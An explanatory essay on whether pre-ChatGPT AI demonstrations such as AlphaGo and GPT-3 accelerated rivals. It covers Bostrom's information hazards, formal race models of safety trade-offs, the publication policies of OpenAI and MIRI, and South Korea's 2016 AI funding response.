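# How public AI demonstrations before ChatGPT were said to speed up competition

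## What it means for a demonstration to speed up competitors

Between 2016 and 2022, AI laboratories staged or published demonstrations that many people believed had pushed governments and rival laboratories to spend more on AI. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program that Google's London laboratory DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the South Korean government responded two days after the match with a plan to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI by 2020.

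The question, in that case and in the later ones, is how much sooner governments and rivals acted than they would have without the demonstration. Some people in and around the laboratories worried that announcing a capability would make rivals hurry, shortening the expected time until AI reached a given level and leaving researchers less time to make the systems safe. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the GPT-4 language model in 2023, calls this worry "acceleration risk", meaning the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings advanced AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

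### The demonstrations and what the laboratories released

A capability demonstration is a public event, paper, product or sample output that shows an AI system doing something nobody had shown before. The form matters because a match played on a stage gives a rival much less to work with than a model anyone can download.

All of these systems rest on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually changes these numbers until the program does its task well, and the final values are called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.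 Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study finished in December 2022, estimates that the computing for that final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, which is why developers guard them. With API access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets outsiders send requests to the model over the internet. They can then learn what the model can do, but they learn much less about how to build one.

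| Date | Demonstration | Developer | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | AlphaGo's win over a professional Go player | DeepMind | A paper in *Nature* |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol | DeepMind | Five public games |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in China | DeepMind | Three public games |
| August 2017 | A bot's win over a professional at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI | A match on stage |
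| February 2019 | GPT-2, which writes coherent passages of text | OpenAI | A paper, samples and a small version; the largest version's weights in November 2019 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, which picks up new language tasks from a few examples | OpenAI | A paper, then API access from June |
| January 2021 | DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions | OpenAI | Sample images |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2, with much more realistic pictures | OpenAI | Samples and limited access |
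| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator | Stability AI and academic partners | The weights |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, a conversational language model | OpenAI | A free website |

It can be hard to date a demonstration. According to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016), by January 2016 DeepMind had already published its findings in *Nature* and Lee had agreed to the March match. So specialists had the method, and evidence that it could beat a professional, weeks before the games in Seoul. The match added an audience and a win over one of the strongest players alive. To explain a decision made in late March 2016, we need to know which of these the decision-makers were responding to: the published findings, the win over Lee, or the public attention.

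### Hazards from true information

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and predates all of these systems. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A laboratory that exaggerates what its system can do may also start a rush, but the definition excludes that case because the information is false.

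Bostrom then sorted the hazards partly by the kind of information communicated. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the closest equivalent would be published model weights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible can also make others more likely to try to build one and succeed. After Hiroshima, every government knew that such a bomb worked, whatever the Manhattan Project still kept secret.

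An attention hazard arises when somebody draws notice to an idea or fact that is already public. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary could try countless things, so pointing to the few potent ones saves the adversary most of the work of searching. Publishing an idea doesn't always draw attention to it right away. Cottier (2022) observed in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that the surge of excitement about GPT-3 came some time after the paper, when people with API access began posting the model's outputs on Twitter. Bostrom also warned that conspicuous secrecy can draw attention, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

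If attention is a separate hazard, a laboratory might reduce that hazard by releasing the same system more quietly. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters chosen for their track records about this. They predicted that a quieter communications strategy than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration, as would delaying the launch by another six months. But OpenAI added that, judging from its own recent releases, a quiet launch may do little to slow competitors when the capability is new and easy for the public to try.

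Bostrom also named a competitiveness hazard, the risk that a competitor learns something, grows stronger and so weakens one's own position. This ordinary commercial worry is narrower than the one about timelines, because a laboratory could keep its lead over every rival and still speed up all of them, itself included. Bostrom described a military version, in which a country far ahead of its enemies introduces new generations of weapons faster, its secrets leak faster as the gap widens, and the only lasting result is that both sides move more quickly towards more destructive arms. Researchers have since built formal models of such races. *Information Hazards* is a catalogue, and Bostrom expressly did not assess how common or serious the hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. The fact that a demonstration fits one of the definitions is therefore not evidence that it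 sped anyone up.

### Four ways a demonstration can move a rival

The simplest way a demonstration can speed up competitors is by proving that something can be done. A researcher who wants a year and a team to work on the same problem no longer has to persuade a manager that it can be solved. If this proof moved a rival, we would expect new projects with the same goal to appear soon afterwards, started by people who did not yet know the details, and perhaps some admissions that the feat had seemed years away. Quick responses are easy to find but harder to interpret. The last game between AlphaGo and Lee took place on 15 March 2016, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and by 31 March Reuters was reporting on a Chinese challenger, in Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016). A team that was ready to challenge AlphaGo within sixteen days had probably been interested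 in computer Go already.

Beyond proving that something is possible, a demonstration can show which method works, which tells rivals where to put their effort. The researcher Toby Shevlane, whom Cottier quotes, reported that some researchers thought the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the model. OpenAI had not released the model's weights, but the paper showed many onlookers that a very large network, given enough data and compute, acquires impressive abilities without any wholly new technique. This kind of influence is unusually easy to trace, because papers cite their predecessors and list their settings, which outsiders can compare. The volunteer collective EleutherAI took many of the settings for its own large language model from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for good ones. Rethink Priorities estimated that this saved it about a month, with a range of zero to three months.

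A demonstration can also free up money, both in governments and inside organisations. Public spending can be traced through dated announcements and budget lines, but outsiders often can't see a company's internal reallocation and have to rely on what employees are willing to tell. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Such remarks are valuable and rare, but also vague. Irving did not specify whether the push came from advance knowledge of GPT-3, from the paper or from the publicity.

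Records of spending can also mislead because funders have their own motives. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane found that every 2019 project to copy GPT-2 that he examined had used Google's cloud computing service, and that two had received the computing power free. A student involved told him that Google wanted to show off its own chips against those of its competitor NVIDIA. By this account, Google donated the computing power because it was competing over hardware, and GPT-2 provided the opportunity.

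Lastly, a demonstration can draw talent into the field. Students choose a different degree, engineers change jobs, and universities open programmes. Evidence of this would appear late, in applications, enrolments and hiring records. McFaul and colleagues note that by 2023, ten leading South Korean universities offered government-funded graduate programmes in AI. But that was seven years after AlphaGo's match, and many other things could have persuaded a ministry or a student. Of the four effects, this is probably the hardest to attribute to a single event. It may still matter a lot, since Rethink Priorities ranked a shortage of people with the right engineering expertise as the second largest obstacle to building models like GPT-3, after the difficulty of getting enough compute.

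Which of these effects matters most depends on what the rival lacks. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. They lacked the conviction that such a model would be useful and that making language models larger would improve them predictably. A convincing paper may give a rival in that position nearly everything it still needs. A university group could be wholly convinced by the same paper and still be unable to pay for the training. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of later models, ahead of donated compute and free software tools. The ranking deserves some caution because it generalises from nine language models, and Cottier says that many of the study's main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

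### After, because of, and faster overall

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a rival acted or succeeded than it would have without the demonstration. As a formula it is trivial:

acceleration = (date on which the rival would have succeeded anyway) − (date on which it did succeed)

Only the actual date of a rival's system is on record. The date it would have appeared without the demonstration has to be estimated, and most of the work in testing for causation goes into making that estimate less arbitrary. The interval between the demonstration and the rival's response only measures how long the rival took to follow. DeepMind produced Gopher, a language model better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The interval would also be seven months if DeepMind had produced Gopher on the same date without any influence from GPT-3. Cottier's best guess was that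 GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months each, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. Applied to Gopher, this would mean that without GPT-3 the model would have appeared around June 2021, but perhaps as early as January 2021 or as late as June 2022.

People who say that a demonstration "started a race" usually conflate three claims: that a rival acted after it, that the rival acted because of it, and that the whole field moved faster as a result. Gopher is a useful example for telling them apart.

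That DeepMind finished Gopher after the GPT-3 paper is a matter of dates, and nobody need dispute it.

If Irving's recollection is right, DeepMind had begun the work before GPT-3, so GPT-3 did not cause the project, but it may well have caused the project to get more support and finish sooner. Many causal claims about demonstrations are probably similar, in that the demonstration changed the timing or size of something already under way. Such claims are easy to overstate because "GPT-3 led to Gopher" sounds much like "GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by some months", and only the second, weaker claim has support.

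The field as a whole moves faster only if a capability arrives earlier than it would have from anyone. Gopher is a plausible candidate because it outperformed GPT-3, so anything that hastened Gopher also hastened the best language model then in existence. Yet DeepMind published nothing about it until December 2021, and until then other laboratories could learn little from it. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 as a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Even if GPT-3 was the entire cause of OPT-175B, the frontier did not move, because OPT-175B only roughly matched a two-year-old model and DeepMind had held a better one for seventeen months. OPT-175B did make the weights available to hundreds or thousands of researchers. This is diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, and it can speed up the leaders only indirectly, for instance when they pick up techniques that the newcomers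 publish or feel pressed to release sooner.

It is also hard to tell whether government spending after a demonstration sped up competitors. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching South Korea the importance of AI before it was too late. Her explanation is evidence of why the government acted, but it does not show whether the money was new or would have gone to similar research under another name, or whether it helped the leading laboratories advance.

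## Early arguments and models about revealing capabilities in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute modeled a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger generally grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, and they called this an information hazard. *AI and Society* published the journal version in 2016, the year AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

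The model is about the chance of disaster. It can show whether what teams learn leads them to take more or fewer precautions, but it contains no dates, so it can't show whether a demonstration makes powerful AI arrive sooner.

### The 2013 race model

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

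A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, most gaps between teams are too wide to close that way. If *µ* is 0.5, a weak team that abandons safety can overtake a strong one that doesn't.

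Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They suggested that teams might get there gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. They solved for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's victory at the same safety level is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Against this, the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

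*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

Armstrong and colleagues thought this case, in which teams don't know their own capabilities, was close to the real situation in 2013. Researchers knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses

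*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

Weak teams now take the greatest risks. A team's safety level matters only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose gives up little by cutting its precautions.

**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability, and all that matters is the gap *∆* between the two strongest teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must go below *s* − *∆*, so winning is worth at most about *s* − *∆* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to chase once these are equal, which happens when

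*s* = *∆*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

So a leader far in front can afford to be careful, and a leader with somebody right behind takes almost no precautions at all.

### A worked example with two teams

Take two teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1.5. One has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.8.

If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75. The stronger team wins by 0.45 to 0.05, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number, which gives 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker. The stronger team still wins, but the risk is now 40%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level at 0.4, the gap between the two capabilities, which is just low enough that its rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The risk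 rises to 60%.

The same team wins in all three cases, so the extra risk has bought nobody anything.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the teams' capabilities. If the weaker team's capability were 1.1 instead of 0.8, public information would raise the risk to 90%. If it were 0.3, the risk would fall to 10%, lower than with private information or with none. For a leader at 1.2, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private whenever the rival's capability is below 0.6. Even in the 2013 model, disclosure helps in some races and harms in others, and the finding about information hazards holds only on average.

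Averaging over every capability the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |

With the values from the worked example, most of the added danger comes from teams learning about themselves. The risk doubles when teams learn their own capability, then rises by only two percentage points when they also learn their rival's. A laboratory that watches a rival succeed with a familiar method may learn mainly how far its own people and computers could take that method. This is closer to the step from no information to private information than to the step from private to public information.

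Public information does more harm when *µ* is larger. With private information, the winner is risky only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*µⁿ*. With public information, the winner is risky if the two strongest teams are close in capability, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/*µ*. At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private, as it clearly is in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added that secrecy may hinder the trust that teams would need to agree to slow down.

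### Rivals who learn that they are far apart

In the 2013 model a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thought this too extreme and added luck. They kept the rest of the set-up for two competitors, but made the chance that competitor *i* beats competitor *j*

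exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)],

where *k* is the score from before (capability minus safety) and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and at *m* = 50 more than 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

Making capabilities public now has two opposed effects. Rivals who find out that they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Rivals who find out that they are close take fewer precautions in order to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on *m*. When luck plays a big part, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, and rivals who can see a wide gap between them quickly become more careful. Rivals who know only their own capability don't learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so they keep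 taking risks.

The journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), includes a simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. Public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. The 2013 result therefore holds if a small lead reliably wins the race and the rivals dislike each other enough. Even then, the difference in risk may be slight. With the same *µ* and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5% in both conditions.

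Whether AI development is decisive in this sense is an empirical question, and Emery and colleagues described how it might or might not be. If researchers can reach very advanced AI by running known algorithms on more data and computing power, a team with a lead will probably keep it, and teams reduce the danger by hiding their progress. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, a team that is behind may stumble on the right one, and openness about capabilities is safer. GPT-3 doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it also gave people a reason to believe in scaling up known methods. Rivals who see such a demonstration learn where they stand, and may also come to believe that the race is more decisive than they had thought. The formal model can't represent this change in belief, because it treats *m* as fixed and known to everybody.

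The early history of the atomic bomb illustrates such a change. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long its bombs would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. On this reading, growing certainty about the method made it worthwhile to sacrifice safety and openness for speed.

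Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They gave the winner's precautions a weight *γ* between 0.5 and 1 and the loser's a weight of 1 − *γ*. The danger is greater when *γ* is lower, because losers tend to be weaker competitors who take more risks, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. The change brings the model closer to a world where a demonstration leads many organisations to build and release similar systems, and where a system that finishes second can still do harm.

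### Sputnik, missiles and what the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues used Cold War history as evidence. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States already had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After Sputnik he did, and the first American satellite went up four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues saw Sputnik as a public demonstration between close rivals, and so as a case in which openness intensifies a race.

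The missile race of the same years went differently. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", without showing that they could. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. They contrast both episodes with South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and did not set off a comparable rush among its rivals.

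The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the model, one for each combination of openness and distance between rivals, so the cases don't test it. Four months is far too short to develop a satellite from nothing, so Sputnik must have sped up a project already well under way, much as GPT-3 seems to have done for DeepMind's Gopher. The larger response was financial, with the United States spending more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966 to win the space race. In both models, however, competitors can't respond to news about a rival by raising more money. Their capability is fixed, and they can change only how much safety to give up.

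Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed fixed budgets, and therefore a fixed set of competitors, to focus on the choice between safety and performance. But the main worry about public AI demonstrations is that they attract new money and new competitors. South Korea's government, for instance, responded to AlphaGo's win with a funding plan, though the country was hardly a rival of DeepMind at the time.

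The 2013 formulas allow any number of teams, so they can give a rough estimate of how much risk a newcomer might add. In the table above, adding a third team raises the risk from 51.9% to 63.0% with public information, and from 25% to 50% with none. Going from private to public information with two teams adds only 1.9 points. In this example, then, a demonstration that attracted one more serious competitor would raise the risk much more than one that only told the existing competitors how they compared. But when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, extra teams can make the race safer, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak enough to gamble. The formulas also assume that every newcomer's capability is drawn from the same range as the other teams', which overstates the capability of most organisations that took up AI after seeing a demonstration.

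The models also don't include learning *how* to build something. In practice, a rival who reads a paper about a new system learns about the author's capability and gains some capability too. A demonstration can also bring the demonstrator more resources. Emery and colleagues described this as a dilemma for technology firms, which may need the prestige and attention from demonstrating a capability to raise funds, even though the demonstration helps their competitors. They did not model firms that choose how much to reveal, leaving that to later work.

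In both models, every competitor is also assumed to understand the danger and weigh it against the prize. That probably doesn't describe a ministry drawing up an AI budget in 2016. A newcomer who sees no risk of disaster would take fewer precautions than the models predict, so the models would understate the harm. But if the systems demonstrated were never dangerous enough to cause a disaster, as AlphaGo plainly wasn't, the models apply only to some later stage of the race, and the relevant harm of an early demonstration is that it leaves less time to prepare for that stage.

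### Bostrom on openness about capabilities

A few years after the race model, its co-author Nick Bostrom discussed these omitted effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The paper distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argues that these kinds of openness have different consequences. A laboratory might, for example, announce what its system can do without explaining how, or share its safety methods but not the rest of its research.

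Bostrom's main argument against openness concerned code and science. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front when somebody is about to build superintelligent AI. In such a tight race, a careful leader may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A team that spent that time on it might lose its lead to somebody less careful. A careful team could also lose its lead if safety reduces performance, for example if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In terms of the 2013 model, sharing code shrinks the gap *∆*, so the leader takes fewer precautions.

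Bostrom worried less about faster progress itself than about the race tightening. He thought that openness about basic research probably does speed up AI somewhat, which would leave less time to solve the problem of controlling it, but he expected any extra openness to have only a modest effect on speed. He also saw advantages in openness. Existing techniques would spread faster and do more good, outside researchers could contribute to safety, and a small group would find it harder to monopolise the benefits of AI.

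Bostrom reached no firm verdict on openness about capabilities. One benefit is that people who know what AI can do, and what its developers expect next, can plan for it. Better forecasts of the danger could also bring more investment in safety where it is needed. A government that wanted to take control of a leading project could see when and where to step in, though Bostrom did not decide whether this would be good. Openness about code tends to make such a takeover harder, because it spreads development across many places.

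The opposing argument was the race model. Bostrom described it in an endnote as "one simple model" in which transparency about capabilities makes the race worse even if it reveals nothing useful for designing AI. So by 2017 Bostrom, who had helped identify the hazard, was weighing it against the value of foresight rather than treating it as a general case for secrecy.

He noted that some laboratories might inform only the audiences they consider most constructive. Technocrats might favour this because they fear that wide public attention would produce more argument than understanding, as they think it did in Europe's debates over genetically modified crops. Believers in direct democracy would object that programmers, executives and officials shouldn't settle such questions among themselves. A match broadcast to the world rules out this selective approach, and any foresight it offers reaches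 people who might build AI as well as those who might regulate it.

The distinction between revealing a capability and revealing the science behind it can be difficult to apply to actual demonstrations. AlphaGo's games in Seoul revealed a capability, but they also provided much stronger evidence that the method DeepMind had already published would scale to the strongest human players. Bostrom's earlier notion of an attention hazard applies here, because revealing a capability can draw rivals to published science and make it more useful to them, even when no new science is disclosed.

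He also argues in the essay that if the critical stage of AI development is far off, secrecy now would do little to preserve a lead, because the information a laboratory publishes today will probably have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could start out open and become closed later, but a policy of openness that it can reverse does not guarantee that it will share the eventual benefits.

### Publishing less becomes a policy in 2018

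OpenAI adopted something like that sequence. In private emails from early 2016, its founders had discussed becoming less open. OpenAI made this expectation public in its *Charter* (2018), which set out the principles it meant to follow in its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

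OpenAI didn't explain the concerns in that clause or mention racing or misuse there, but it addressed both elsewhere in the Charter. Under "Long-term safety", it wrote that it worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under another heading, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity.

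The Charter doesn't connect its publication clause to its passage on racing, though it is reasonable to read them together because both concern safety and appear in the same document. The passage on racing is expressly about "late-stage" development, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to withholding a result in 2018 because a rival might speed up. The word "security" in the publication clause, if anything, more naturally refers to misuse. OpenAI also wrote that policy work and advocacy would not be enough and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI. An organisation with that aim has reasons to develop AI faster as well as reasons to withhold its results.

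The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studied how to make very advanced AI safe, went further that November. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares gave several reasons, which did not include misuse or rivals spurring each other on.

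The most relevant reason was that safety research might produce insights that make AI more capable. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed bounds on the error, makes computations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like that, the institute should spread them widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's results were like probability theory, it was much less clear that publishing them would help. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind an insight would be, Soares favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

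This worry about shortening timelines concerns the content of research and has little to do with public demonstrations. MIRI had nothing impressive to show, and Soares wrote that the algorithms it was studying would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He also thought the danger would be smaller if existing deep learning methods were already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities research.

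Much of the rest of Soares's case was about how researchers think. Staff reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and that they could brainstorm more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-formed thoughts. He expected the policy to hurt MIRI considerably by making it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, and by preventing researchers elsewhere from building on its work in progress.

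Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) covered the different motives together. It reported MIRI's fear of helping to create an unchecked superintelligent machine, mentioned that AI researchers were quietly debating how to respond to malicious use, and quoted the publication clause from OpenAI's Charter. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of carrying out that clause. He thought it was useful that MIRI had gone first, if only because others could see what happened.

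## AlphaGo and South Korea's 2016 funding plan

Two years before OpenAI and MIRI said they would publish less, DeepMind had shown AlphaGo to a worldwide audience. Go is played by two people placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and it has far too many possible continuations for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow them down. One suggested moves, and DeepMind trained it first on human games and then by having the program play against itself. The other estimated which side would win from a given position. A search procedure then looked ahead along the most promising lines. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, calls these "fairly standard pieces" that students in a Cornell course would mostly recognise. The combination was new, and so was how well it played. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. According to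 Wikipedia, no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap before, and DeepMind held back the news until *Nature* published the method on 27 January 2016. Between 9 and 15 March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player than Fan, 4–1 in Seoul, in games that anyone could watch live online. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

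Lee Sedol had heard that the program was strong when he accepted the match in January, but he said he was confident of winning "at least this time", the World Economic Forum reported. Go is a source of national pride in South Korea, and Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* describes Lee's defeat as the moment when AI became personal for Koreans. *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) credits the match with making the terms "artificial intelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution" familiar to the general public. The *Nature* paper describing the method had not done this in the six weeks before the match.

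### The announcement of 17 March

Two days after the last game, the government announced a 1 trillion won plan that ran to 2020 and had two main parts. The science ministry would run large "flagship" research projects, and a group of companies including Samsung, LG, Hyundai and Naver would set up a research institute. The ministry wanted the institute to be a "pivot" for the country's AI research, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. President Park Geun-hye also created a council of 20 officials and industry experts to overhaul public research spending in general. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, citing *Nature*, quotes her calling Korean society "ironically lucky" in her remark about the "AlphaGo shock".

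Some accounts of the plan give a total of 3.5 trillion won, made up of 1 trillion won of public money and 2.5 trillion won of private investment that the government hoped to encourage.

### How much of the trillion was new

The plan's first year was 2016, and the government had set that year's budget before the match. The budget already contained 135.2 billion won for AI research, according to *A Study on Setting Investment Priorities in Intelligent Information* by Lee Dong-wook of KISTEP, the institute that evaluates South Korea's public research programmes. Subtracting this from the plan's trillion won leaves 864.8 billion for the other four years, or about 216 billion a year, 60% more than in 2016.

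Even this overstates the plan's effect, because AI spending was going to rise anyway. Lee Dong-wook projected from the 2016 budget that spending would total 744.1 billion won over the five years, so he estimated that the plan allowed for about 260 billion won of additional investment.

| Public spending on AI research | Total (billion won) | Average per year (billion won) | Yearly average compared with 2016 |
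|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 budget | 135.2 | 135.2 | – |
| Left in the plan for 2017–2020 | 864.8 | 216.2 | +60% |
| Projection for 2017–2020 | 608.9 | 152.2 | +13% |
| Difference between plan and projection | 255.9 | 64.0 | |

So about a quarter of the announced sum was new, roughly $220 million over four years at the exchange rate of the time.

That estimate could be too high or too low. Once the government had promised large sums, ministries and companies competed hard for them, and Lee Dong-wook noted reports of existing projects being relabelled as AI. To the extent that this happened, the AI budget could grow without any more AI research. The estimate could be too low because on 10 August the government also chose AI as one of five areas for "national strategic projects" and announced a 768 billion won AI programme. Lee Dong-wook didn't say how far this overlapped with the March plan.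 If it was all public money and entirely separate, the new commitments of 2016 would come to about 1 trillion won after all. But by August the government had had five months to find other reasons for spending on AI, so the match is a less convincing explanation for the second sum than for the first.

Little of the existing 2016 budget went to the kind of research that had produced AlphaGo. Brain science and engineering received 47.6 billion won, while machine learning, the field to which AlphaGo's neural networks belong, received 2.9 billion, or about 2% of the total. Lee Dong-wook asked experts to compare fields in pairs, and they ranked machine learning as the most important of the core AI technologies. He recommended concentrating the additional money on machine learning, on chips modelled on the brain and on combining AI with other fields. By following this advice, the government could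 have greatly changed its machine learning research with a fairly small sum.

### What was under way before the match

Officials were considering a national AI policy by the summer of 2015. On 19 August, ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, began a study for the president's science advisory council. Oh Jin-tae, Yoon Jang-woo and colleagues (2015) delivered it on 16 December as *Proposal on National Competitiveness Elevation and Business Innovation Plan for Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaGo can't have prompted the study, which began before the games against Fan Hui and ended before DeepMind told anyone outside the company about them.

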